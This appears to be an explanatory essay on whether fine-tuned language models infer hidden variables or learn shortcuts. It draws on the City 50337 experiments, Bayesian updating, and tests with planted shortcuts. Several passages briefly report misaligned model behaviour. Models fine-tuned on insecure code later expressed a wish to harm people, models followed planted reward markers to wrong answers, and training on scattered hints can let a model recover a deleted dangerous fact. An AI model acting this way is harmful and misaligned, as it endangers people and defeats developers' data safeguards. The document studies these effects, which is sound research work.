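# Telling latent inference from shortcut learning in fine-tuned language models

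## Fine-tuning on scattered evidence, and two explanations of what is learned

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers pretrain it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the words that came next in the text become more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. Companies fine-tune a model to give it a tone, a format or a body of facts. Researchers also use fine-tuning as an experiment, choosing the examples and observing how training on them changes the model's behaviour.

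Sometimes the behaviour changes in ways that no example asked for. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned chat models on questions about a place that they named only "City 50337". A typical document asked for the distance between Santiago and City 50337 and supplied the answer, 11,800 kilometres. No document gave the city's name, its country or anything else about it. Yet a model with this training, when someone asks what City 50337 is, can answer that it is Paris. (The real training set also contained compass directions, for instance that City 50337 lies north of Kinshasa. The example works the same way with distances alone.)

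The identity of City 50337 is a latent variable, a hidden quantity that generates the training examples but never appears in them. The researchers know that the code stands for Paris and compute every answer from the coordinates of Paris. The model gets only the answers, and a single answer is not enough to identify the city. A distance of 11,800 kilometres from Santiago puts the city somewhere on a ring around Santiago that passes through many places. A distance of 16,900 kilometres from Sydney gives another ring. Two rings on a globe cross in at most two points, and a third distance normally settles which of them is right. To produce the word "Paris", the model must also have learned in pretraining where Santiago and Sydney are and which city lies where the rings meet.

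Treutlein and colleagues made the distances imprecise so that the answers would not simply match figures the model had memorised in pretraining. They added a random error of up to 200 kilometres in either direction, converted about half of the distances to miles and rounded the result to the nearest hundred. They also left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one, since a close neighbour would reveal its location. For each hidden city, they used 500 known cities, two kinds of question (distance and direction) and five phrasings, for a total of 5,000 documents. Comparisons among the hidden cities added another 45.

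If someone pasted a few hundred of these distances into a prompt, the text a model receives when a person uses it, the model could work through them in writing. Out-of-context reasoning is reaching a conclusion from training data when neither the evidence nor the reasoning is in the prompt. Here the prompt contains a question about City 50337, which the model has to answer without any written working, and a standing instruction that is the same in training and testing. The instruction describes the model as the assistant of a GPS company that gives every city a code, so the model has a hint that City 50337 is a real city, but no hint about which one.

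The idea goes back to *Taken out of context* (2023), in which Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and then tested whether a model prompted as Pangolin would reply in German. They took the term "out-of-context" from an early version of *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues. The 2024 experiments that replaced the stated fact with its scattered consequences mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have since been superseded. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the main versions. Later work, such as *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), by Wang, Engels and colleagues, has run two of the tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

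Treutlein and colleagues worried that a developer might delete a dangerous fact from the training data but leave hints of it across many harmless-looking documents. A model that can combine the hints can still learn the fact, and nobody will find it written down in the data. If the model has only learned to answer one type of question, the worry is much smaller.

### The formal set-up

Treutlein and colleagues describe all their experiments with one latent state and two functions that generate text from it. The latent state, *z*, belongs to a set *Z* of possible states. In the running example *Z* can be the set of the world's cities, and *z* is Paris. The function φ_T (T for training) turns *z* into training documents. The function φ_E (E for evaluation) turns the same *z* into test questions with their correct answers. In symbols:

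d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ∈ D ∼ φ_T(z)

Q ∼ φ_E(z)

*D* is the collection of training documents, *Q* is the collection of test questions, and ∼ means "sampled from". An experimenter fixes *z*, samples documents from φ_T(*z*) and fine-tunes the model on them. The experimenter then samples questions from φ_E(*z*) and asks the model each one with no training documents in the prompt, so any information about *z* that the model uses beyond what the question contains must come from its weights.

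The test questions differ in form from the training documents. φ_T produces documents that give distances, while φ_E produces questions about the country of City 50337, its name or its food. Answering them also requires knowledge and skills from pretraining, because no table of distances shows that people in France eat macarons.

The definition also requires that the model can do well on the questions in *Q* only by learning *z* from the training data. Stating this requirement does not guarantee that any particular question meets it. A model might answer "Paris" for some reason that has little to do with the distances, and an experimenter has to rule out such reasons case by case. Treutlein and colleagues recognise this and compare their models with several baselines.

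### Five tasks

The same scheme also applies to hidden values other than places. Treutlein and colleagues built five tasks on it. The table gives one example from each, with simplified names for the functions and binary variables.

| Task | Latent variable | Training example | Test question (correct answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | Distance between City 50337 and Sydney: 16,900 km | What country is City 50337 located in? (France) |
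| Coins | The coin KLS lands heads with probability 0.7 | Code that flips KLS once and prints the result: "H" in one document, "T" in another | After 100 flips of KLS, which is more likely, 70 heads or 80? (70) |
| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | Code that prints f(19): 6 | What function does f compute? (x // 3, in Python notation) |
| Mixture of Functions | The pair of functions x − 1 and 3x | Inputs 76, 45, −19 with outputs 75, 44, −20, and no function name | Which of these five functions could have produced the outputs? (x − 1 and 3x) |
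| Parity Learning | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | Code that prints the remainder of X2 + X3 + X1 after division by 2: 1 | What is the value of X2? (0) |

Some test questions, called reflection questions, ask directly for the value of the latent variable, as the one about f does. Others ask for something that follows from the value, such as the country.

Coins differs from the rest because its data is random. Each document reports a single flip, and a coin that favours heads still lands tails fairly often, so the hidden value can be inferred only from how often heads comes up across documents. Telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% accuracy would take at least 122 flips, even with the best possible decision rule. Each run (one complete fine-tuning of one model) includes four coins: two fair, one biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails.

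The Functions task trains the model to predict the outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions, each identified only by six random letters, for whole numbers between −99 and 98. It is the only task in which some of the training data has the same form as a test. For eight of the functions, the training documents included calculations that combined functions, for example by feeding the output of one into another. Treutlein and colleagues then tested combinations of functions that had never appeared in such calculations. A correct answer on this test is somewhat weaker evidence than a correct answer to a kind of question absent from training, because the model has had practice with the format.

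In the Mixture of Functions task, the latent variable has no name. In the other tasks, a label such as "City 50337" shows that there is something to identify, and the model could store what it learns under that label. In Mixture of Functions, each document shows three inputs with their outputs and never mentions a function. For each run, the researchers pick two functions out of five, and each document uses one of the two. The latent variable is the pair, which no single document shows.

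Parity Learning has eight variables, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each document reveals only whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even, which by itself is usually not enough to determine any of the variables. Learning theorists have long used this as an example of a problem that is hard to learn from data.

In the tasks with names, the pairing of names and values changes from run to run, so an accidental association between the digits 50337 and France could help one model but not ten models with ten different codes for Paris.

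### Latent inference or a shortcut

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers "Paris". One explanation is latent inference, a change in training that makes the model act on the value of the latent variable across many kinds of question. On this explanation, fine-tuning has in effect connected the code with Paris, so the model can also answer questions about City 50337's country, language and food. This does not require anything like deliberation during training, only that the adjustments that made the distances easier to predict also led the model to treat City 50337 as Paris.

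The other explanation is that the model learns a shortcut, a surface regularity that predicts the training answers without depending on the latent variable as such. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing because it had learned positions rather than shapes.

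Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The definition used here is instead based on what the rule depends on. Under this definition, a shortcut could still work after a particular change of question, which is the possibility an experimenter most needs to worry about.

A shortcut for distance questions need not produce the word "Paris", so a model that relies on one needs another way to reach the right name. It might guess. Paris is among the first cities that come up in any text about cities, and Treutlein and colleagues hid only famous ones (the others were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos). They chose famous cities because, when they hid Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended towards Istanbul, the better-known city, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the data. But famous cities are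 also the ones a model is most likely to guess. The model might instead rely on loose association. Travel pages in the pretraining data may well print figures near 16,900 kilometres next to "Sydney" and "Paris", and the model could link the code to the name through those figures. The added noise makes this harder but doesn't rule out a link through approximate figures.

### Why the training task cannot decide

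The obvious check is to see how well the model predicts distances, including distances to cities that were missing from its training data. It turns out to be of little use here. Take Melbourne, and assume that the training documents included Sydney but not Melbourne. A model that treats City 50337 as Paris can answer with the distance from Paris to Melbourne, a little under 17,000 kilometres. A model without any such connection can reuse the Sydney figure. Melbourne and Sydney are about 700 kilometres apart, and by the triangle inequality the distances from any one point to two cities can never differ by more than the distance between those cities:

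|d(City 50337, Melbourne) − d(City 50337, Sydney)| ≤ d(Melbourne, Sydney)

Apart from the added noise, then, the borrowed answer is off by at most 700 kilometres, or about 4 per cent, and an average over several neighbouring cities would usually be closer. The procedure never identifies City 50337, and it would work just as well for an invented city in the middle of the ocean.

Fine-tuning does not distinguish latent inference from shortcut learning. The algorithm adjusts the weights based only on the probability that the model gives to the correct answers in documents from φ_T. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities on those documents get the same score, even if they would answer a question about food differently. Testing the model on held-back distance questions does not separate them either, because φ_T generated those questions too. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point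 about the stars and moons. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) all sort the pictures correctly, so no test with pictures of the same kind can show which of them a network uses.

A model can also learn the location properly but use it only for distances. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, produced something close to this with small networks. Park trained a network from scratch on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, including distances, angles and whether two line segments cross. The network received only code numbers for the cities, never coordinates. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on examples of a single task involving them, mixed with some of the older data. A network fine-tuned on angles could use the new cities in the other tasks to a significant degree,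 but one fine-tuned on distances could use them only for distances, even though it had already learned all seven tasks for the real cities.

This is nearly identical to the running example, including the use of distances as the training task, and it shows that a network can succeed at the training task without any transfer. It is weaker evidence of how large language models will behave. Park worked with small networks and synthetic data, and did not identify the mechanism that makes distances behave differently from angles. The network also had to build a representation for each invented city, whereas a large language model already has a rich representation of Paris and only needs to connect the code to it.

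## What belief updating predicts and what a shortcut predicts

If a model has come to treat City 50337 as Paris, it has used the training documents as evidence. Bayes' rule specifies exactly how evidence should change a belief, meaning the probability a learner assigns to each possible value. The rule predicts much more about a fine-tuned model than a correct answer, and each kind of shortcut can produce only some of the predicted behavior.

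### Bayes' rule for a latent variable

For a latent variable *z* and training documents *D*, the rule is

p(z | D) ∝ p(z) × p(d₁ | z) × p(d₂ | z) × … × p(dₙ | z)

The prior, p(*z*), is the probability of the value *z* before the learner sees any documents. The likelihood, p(*d* | *z*), is the probability of document *d* if *z* is the true value, and the posterior, p(*z* | *D*), is the probability of *z* after all the documents. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each product by the total over all values gives the probabilities. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the documents are independent once *z* is fixed, as flips of one coin are.

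To compare two values *a* and *b*, divide one posterior by the other. The total cancels:

p(a | D) / p(b | D) = [p(a) / p(b)] × [p(d₁ | a) / p(d₁ | b)] × … × [p(dₙ | a) / p(dₙ | b)]

The left side is the posterior odds. On the right stand the prior odds and then one likelihood ratio for each document, which is the weight of that document as evidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

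log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

Suppose the coin KLS lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and the learner starts with odds of 1 to 9 that it is heads-heavy. Each document that reports heads is three times as probable if the coin is heads-heavy, so it multiplies the odds by 3. Two such documents make the odds even, and four make them 9 to 1. Over the four documents, the probability that the coin is heads-heavy rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%, while the log-odds in base 3 rise in equal steps from −2 to 2. Equal steps in log-odds produce an S-shaped curve in probability, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

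### Five predictions

A learner that follows the rule uses one conclusion for every kind of question. The probability of an answer *y* to a question *q* is

p(y | q, D) = Σ p(y | q, z) × p(z | D), summed over all values z

and the training documents affect it only through the posterior. After four heads, the learner gives heads on the next flip a probability of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, and it gives a probability of 0.9 to the statement that KLS favours heads. Anyone who knows one of these figures can calculate the other. So if training improves the answers to one kind of question, it has to improve the others to a matching degree, including kinds that never occurred in the training data.

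Each independent piece of evidence, such as another head in a series of coin flips, raises the log-odds by the same amount. A document that only rewords an earlier report adds nothing, because once the learner has the original, the rewording is equally probable under either hypothesis. In real models, the log-odds seem to grow more slowly than this, at least when the evidence is in the prompt and the weights stay fixed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers in character, such as a psychopath's, and measured how readily the model kept answering in that character. The log-odds grew roughly in proportion to N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α lies between 0 and 1. If α were 0.5, doubling the total weight of evidence would take four times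 as many examples.

Less plausible values need more evidence. If each document favours the hypothesis 3 to 1, a model needs two documents to reach even odds from 1 to 9, four from 1 to 81 and six from 1 to 729. Bigelow and colleagues shifted the starting odds by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Their fitted formula then predicted how many examples the model needed to reach even odds, and its predictions had a 0.97 correlation with the results. In fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 tended towards Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara, which looks like the effect of a prior.

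Conflicting evidence cancels according to its weight. One tail multiplies the odds on the heads-heavy coin by a third, which cancels one head. A document that reports two tails multiplies the odds by a ninth, which cancels two heads. If a learner sees three documents with one head each and two documents with two tails each, most of the documents favour the heads-heavy coin, but together they multiply the odds on it by 27/81, or a third. A learner that only counted documents would raise the odds when it should lower them.

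Finally, the order of the evidence doesn't matter, because a product is the same whatever the order of its factors. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain that Bayesian inference from independent observations of a latent variable gives exchangeable predictions. They also explain that, by a theorem of de Finetti, any system with exchangeable predictions is equivalent, under mild conditions, to Bayesian inference about some latent variable. That variable could be different from the one the experimenter has in mind, such as the frequency of a word. Fine-tuning also does not guarantee exchangeability, since each step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced.

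All five predictions depend on the likelihoods, which can be hard to estimate outside designed tasks. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats fine-tuning examples as evidence about the character the model plays as an assistant. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests have later expressed a wish to harm people. This broad change does not appear when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. On the Bayesian reading, requested insecure code has a likelihood ratio near 1 because an honest assistant would write it too.

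A LessWrong commenter on *the persona selection model* objected that the Bayesian explanation would have fitted the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so a model that stayed harmless after training on such code would also have looked Bayesian. This is a fair objection to explanations constructed after the result is known. It is much weaker against the coin and city tasks, where the experimenter can calculate the likelihoods before training.

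### Four shortcuts

The best way to tell shortcuts apart is by what the model's answer depends on. One shortcut is a stored table of training questions and their answers. The model answers a new question by copying the answer to the most similar stored question, as when it gives Sydney's distance for Melbourne. The table has no entry similar to a question about food.

In a more capable version, the model recalls many stored pairs when someone asks about City 50337 and works out the city on the spot. Treutlein and colleagues report some evidence against this in *Connecting the Dots*. They put up to 200 training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt, did not let it write out its reasoning, and found that it essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. If it could not combine documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to have combined recalled ones. The two cases are not fully comparable,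 because fine-tuning used thousands of documents, although going from 10 to 200 in the prompt made little or no difference. The argument is weaker for the two function tasks, where the model beat the baselines from the prompt alone.

Word co-occurrence is a link between words that have appeared together, whatever the text asserted about them. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) tested for it by fine-tuning models on invented facts such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". It then compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". The two probabilities were nearly equal. After this training, Llama 3 8B answered 100% of simple questions correctly, but only 58.2% of questions in multiple-choice form and 38.8% of questions that required combining two facts,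 such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on passages that only implied the facts. Each passage assigned colours to several cities and then gave the colour of Andoria's capital, so the right city appeared with "Andoria" no more often than the wrong ones. Accuracy rose to 98.8% on multiple choice and 92.5% on the two-fact questions. This result is encouraging for experiments on latent variables, whose training data never puts "Paris" next to "City 50337", though approximate distances could still link the two indirectly.

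How much of a model's behavior co-occurrence explains may also depend on the stage of training. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) tracked networks as they trained on child-directed speech, with separate tokens for a thing in the surroundings and for the spoken word. The networks relied early on how often the two tokens occurred together, but their later improvement diverged from those counts. A test on a half-trained model could therefore find a shortcut that further training would replace.

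A general shift in answering style depends on the training data as a whole but not on the item being asked about. After the Coins training, for example, a model might be more likely to call any coin biased, which would be right for the two biased coins and wrong for the two fair ones.

A shift in style is harder to recognise when the data contain only one hidden value. In *weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a model fine-tuned to give outdated bird names also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The model may have picked up a hidden date or just an old-fashioned style. Marks and colleagues mention that training on archaic bird names also produced the statement that the United States has 38 states. That was true only from 1876 to 1889, and an old-fashioned style alone would be unlikely to produce that number. A better check would be to train a second model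 on bird names from another period and see whether its answers shift to that period.

A model may have a favourite answer that it gives whatever its fine-tuning data and whichever item it is asked about. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of a model that sometimes answers "x + 14" when asked to define a function. Testing the model before fine-tuning gives too low a baseline, because it often refuses such questions at that stage. For most of their tests, they therefore used a shuffled-name baseline, which is the rate at which the fine-tuned model gives the correct answer for one hidden item when asked about another. If "x + 14" is right for one function and the model offers it just as often for the other 18, the score and the baseline are equal. This comparison also detects a shift in style, but not a word association tied to one particular name.

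### Which shortcut can imitate which prediction

The table treats each shortcut as a fixed rule and shows how far it could pass for belief updating.

| Prediction | Stored table | Word co-occurrence | Shift in style | Favourite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conclusion serves every kind of question | No | For direct questions | If all hidden items have the same value | If the true value is the favourite |
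| Independent evidence adds | Partly: more pairs cover more questions | Yes, but repeats count as well | Yes, but repeats count as well | No |
| Less plausible values need more evidence | No | Yes: rare words start lower | Yes: unusual styles start lower | Partly: only plausible values come out right |
| Conflicting evidence cancels by weight | No | If every document has equal weight | If every document has equal weight | Only in that nothing changes |
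| Order does not matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Insensitivity to order is the easiest property for a shortcut to imitate. A word count is the same in any order, and a model that always gives a favourite answer will give it whatever order the documents come in. (Real training can make any of these shortcuts sensitive to order if recent documents have a stronger effect.) An experimenter therefore has to show that the evidence affects the model's answers before treating insensitivity to order as a sign of belief updating. The same check is necessary when the evidence is evenly balanced, because a model that ignored every document would look as if it had weighed them perfectly.

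Unequal weights are much harder for a shortcut to imitate, because a shortcut that only counts documents can't give one document the weight of two others. New kinds of question are also much harder, provided that the data hides several items with different values and the values are not all famous. But a model can combine shortcuts, such as a favourite answer for the city and word associations for the food, so success in each column does not establish latent inference.

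### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim about a fine-tuned model is that it acts on the latent variable, which is what latent inference means here. A stronger claim is that it updates approximately as Bayes' rule requires, so that the weight, amount and order of the evidence affect its answers in roughly the right way. An even stronger claim is that it computes Bayes' rule, meaning that something inside the training process or the model corresponds to a prior, likelihoods and their product.

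A system can behave as Bayes' rule predicts without computing it. If every bias of a coin is initially equally probable, the Bayesian probability that the next flip is heads, after *h* heads in *n* flips, is (h + 1)/(n + 2). A program can calculate this from two running counts without representing any hypothesis about the coin. *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (Maloney and Mamassian, 2009) makes a similar point about people, that a process little like Bayesian calculation can combine visual cues almost ideally. It proposes testing instead for transfer, meaning whether someone can handle a new task in a familiar setting, or a familiar task in a new setting, without further learning.

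Discussing language models in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) cautions that close agreement between a network's predictions and a Bayesian calculation does not show that training by gradient steps is Bayesian updating over the weights. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates four requirements: acting like a Bayesian, representing the right beliefs, using those beliefs, and computing with them.

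The opposite mistake is to reject the modest claim because the Bayesian one has failed. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives different probabilities when the same documents come in a different order, so that it does not update as Bayes' rule requires. It may still act on the latent variable, for these reasons:

1. Whether a model acts on the latent variable depends on how its answers hang together after training. If it had settled on Tokyo instead of Paris, its answers about country, language and food would all be different.
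2. Whether it updates as Bayes' rule requires depends on how far each document moved it towards the value it settled on.
3. A learner can reach a value by a route that violates Bayes' rule and afterwards answer every kind of question from that value.
4. A violation on the way therefore does not show that there is no such value at the end.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and one possible case is enough to support it. A learner might give the last hundred documents double weight, so its exact probabilities would depend on the order of the documents. But if it sees 5,000 documents that all point to Paris, it will infer Paris in any order and answer the question about the country accordingly.

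Experiments with evidence in the prompt suggest that models can be imperfect in this mild way. Falck and colleagues found that the predictions of models including GPT-4 drifted when the models filled in missing observations themselves, which exchangeable predictions would not do on average. They concluded that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but measure how much those effects reduce accuracy. With 256 zeros and ones in the prompt, and after a small adjustment to avoid probabilities near zero, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per symbol worse than exact Bayesian predictions. So a model can fail a test of exact exchangeability and still be approximately updating its beliefs. Neither experiment involved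 fine-tuning, where order effects could be far larger.

The argument has a limit, because the kind of failure matters more than the fact that the model failed. If the answer follows whichever document came last, or stays the same whether the model saw ten documents or ten thousand, it is doubtful that the evidence as a whole determined the answer, which weakens the modest claim too.

### A shortcut that covers every case

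Someone might object that the distinction between belief updating and a shortcut disappears when the shortcut is general enough. Suppose a model has a compact rule that correctly answers any question about City 50337, including questions about distances, countries, languages and food. It seems wrong to call this rule a shortcut, because knowing the city's identity just means being able to answer such questions.

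The objection is right about a single link from the code to Paris on which all the answers depend, because that is latent inference as defined here. A collection of separate links, one from the code to France and another from the code to macarons, is different even if it gives the same answers on every test question, because changing one link would leave the others unchanged. It would also be odd for such a collection to arise from documents about distances, which mention neither countries nor food, unless the links had a common source.

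That common source could still be something less specific than Paris. A model that had learned only that City 50337 is somewhere in France would get the country, the language and the macarons right. It would have inferred a latent variable, but it would not have identified the city. Wu argues that tests of what a learner can use should match the generality of the claim, and the same holds for precision. To support the claim that the model has identified Paris, an experimenter needs questions whose answers differ between Paris and Lyon.

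## Training data that fits both explanations

A question whose answer differs between Paris and Lyon is useful because two explanations of the model's behaviour predict different answers to it. An experimenter can plan for such questions before training by choosing training data that fit both an abstract rule and a surface rule. The two rules give different answers on the test items, so the model's answers show which rule it follows.

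Suppose the task is to label sentences 1 or 0. Under the abstract rule, the label is 1 if the main verb ends in "-ing". Under the surface rule, it is 1 if the sentence contains the word "the".

| Use | Sentence | Main verb ends in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, label 1 | The guests who ate were laughing. | Yes | Yes |
| Training, label 0 | Some guests who were eating laughed. | No | No |
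| Test | Some guests who ate were laughing. | Yes | No |
| Test | The guests who were eating laughed. | No | Yes |

Both rules label the training sentences correctly. The grammatical rule labels the third sentence 1 and the fourth 0, and the word rule does the opposite. Every sentence has an "-ing" verb, so looking for those letters isn't enough.

In Bayesian terms, each training label is equally probable under both rules, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and even ten thousand such sentences don't change the odds. The test therefore measures something like the model's prior, which machine-learning researchers call its inductive bias. People have such biases too. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants saw two labelled sentences that fitted two rules, one about negation and one about proper nouns, and were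 not told the category. When negation was the intended rule, participants got every answer right, perhaps because negation stands out to people.

### How much pretraining a preference for grammar takes

This design is called the poverty of the stimulus design, and earlier researchers had tried it on other neural networks. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used it to study how a model's preference changes with the amount of pretraining. They built 20 ambiguous tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. The linguistic features were an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb in "-ing", and the construction in "Sue is eager to sleep" (not the one in "Sue is likely to sleep"). The surface features were sentence length, title case, "the" as the first word, "the" anywhere, and "the" before "a".

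The researchers fine-tuned thirteen versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, on each task. They had pretrained twelve of these themselves, three on each of four amounts of text, and the other was the published model. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by recognising a template.

A model that cannot detect a feature cannot prefer it, so the researchers added nine control tasks, each with one feature and no competing feature. They discarded a result if the same model, at the same learning rate, had scored below 0.7 on the control for either feature, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Most models passed easily, but those with less than 100 million words of pretraining learned the adjective and the "eager" construction poorly.

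The researchers calculated a linguistic bias score on the ambiguous tasks, which is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic rule on the test sentences. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic rule, and −1 means it always follows the surface rule. If the test set is balanced and the model gives the two labels equally often, a score of 0.5 means it follows the linguistic rule 75% of the time.

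They also repeated each task with a few disambiguating examples, whose labels fitted only the linguistic rule. These replaced 10, 30 or 100 sentences in 10,000 (0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data).

| Words of pretraining | Preference with no disambiguating examples | Share at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
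| 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Linguistic, but surface much of the time | Already under way at 0% |

So most of these models could detect the grammar but did not use it. A learner that treated every label as correct would drop the surface rule after one counterexample, but the models trained on 10 million and 100 million words needed more than 30. This may be because the surface rule still fitted over 99% of the data, and a network can memorise a few exceptions.

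The averages hide large differences between features. Even with no disambiguating examples, most models ignored sentence length, but they strongly favored title case. When the surface feature was the word "the", only the published RoBERTa usually followed the grammar without disambiguating examples.

Factors other than the amount of text also change the preference. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on a competition for models trained on small corpora, reports mostly negative scores on the same tasks, but two entries, ELC-BERT and Contextualizer, did much better. Later training also matters. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put ambiguous examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. On two sentence-pair datasets, the original GPT-3 tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while an instruction-tuned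 version tended to follow the meaning. Experimenters therefore have to measure the preference of the model they are using, and the thresholds from 2020 are a poor guide to current models.

### Planting a shortcut

Instead of relying on a feature that language already has, an experimenter can plant one. During training a signal S always matches the right answer, and at test the experimenter breaks the link while leaving the task the same. The shortcut rate is the share of these uncoupled test items on which the model gives the answer that S indicates:

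shortcut rate = (test items on which the answer equals S) / (all uncoupled test items)

Low accuracy shows only that the model went wrong. A high shortcut rate also shows how.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, used this method on small networks trained from scratch to evaluate arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. One kind of network received all of its written working as input, as in the usual "chain of thought". The other, a recursive model, received only the current sub-problem. The planted signal was in the part of the working that the recursive model did not receive.

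In one case, the network first works out a number z, squares it twice and adds a second number. For the training data, the researchers chose the second number so that the total equaled z. If z is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which the task reduces to 1, and adding a second number of 2 gives 3. The network can therefore get the right answer in training either by doing the addition or by copying z from earlier in its working. If the second number is 7 at test, addition gives 8, while copying still gives 3.

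The table gives the results for all six signals, with 300 test expressions in each condition. All columns except the last are for the network with the full working visible.

| Planted signal | Accuracy, signal intact | Accuracy, signal uncoupled | Shortcut rate | Recursive model's accuracy, signal uncoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The early result z | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A hidden intermediate number | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
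| Sum of the first three inner results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three inner results | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Sum of the positions of inner results equal to 0 | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer's position is odd or even | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

The recursive model serves as a control. It learned from the same expressions and mostly stayed accurate, so the training data contained enough information to learn the real computation.

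Some shortcut rates are more informative than others. In the last row, the answer is either true or false and the signal always indicates the wrong one, so every error counts as following the shortcut and the shortcut rate is simply the error rate. When the answer is one of ten digits, a wrong answer would match the signal by chance only about one time in nine, so a rate of 92.7% is strong evidence of copying. For the sum of the last three results, at least 19% of the answers matched neither the truth nor the signal, so the planted shortcut does not fully describe what that network learned.

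Those networks had about 10 million parameters and no pretraining. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on data containing a planted shortcut. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The data were multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. When the researchers moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions. The nonsense label "Florp" was just as effective a shortcut as "Reward".

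The models learned to follow the marker even when it was sometimes wrong in training. In a version with mathematics problems, their tendency to follow it rose steeply with its reliability in training, and was halfway up that rise when the marker was right roughly 86% to 94% of the time.

A shortcut rate also needs a comparison. When Jia and Wu fine-tuned models on the same everyday-knowledge questions without markers, the models chose the wrongly marked option on only 12% to 16% of questions. But a model they fine-tuned only on general instructions did so 59.7% of the time. Part of the effect may therefore be an existing tendency that training on unmarked questions suppressed. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), which studies models that learn to rate image quality, compares models trained with an informative cue to models trained with the same cue assigned at random. Both groups see the cue during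 training, and only its predictive value differs.

### Models that learn both rules

Without any markers, Jia and Wu's models still answered 72% to 78% of the everyday-knowledge questions correctly on average. They could do the task but also followed the marker when there was one, so testing them only with markers or only without them would have missed one of the two behaviors. In a related check on two of the models, each ranked the right option highest without the marker and the wrongly marked option highest with it on about 80% of questions. The shortcut did more damage on the mathematics problems, where accuracy without the marker was 32% to 41%, compared with 81% to 87% in models whose training marker was right only half the time. The two experiments differed in several ways, so the reason for the contrast is unclear.

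The same test would work for the city task. An experimenter could add one tag to every document about the code for Paris and a different tag to every document about the code for Tokyo, then ask about City 50337, which is Paris, with the Paris tag, with no tag and with the Tokyo tag. A model that answers "Paris" with no tag and "Tokyo" with the Tokyo tag has connected the code to Paris, but the tag overrides that connection.

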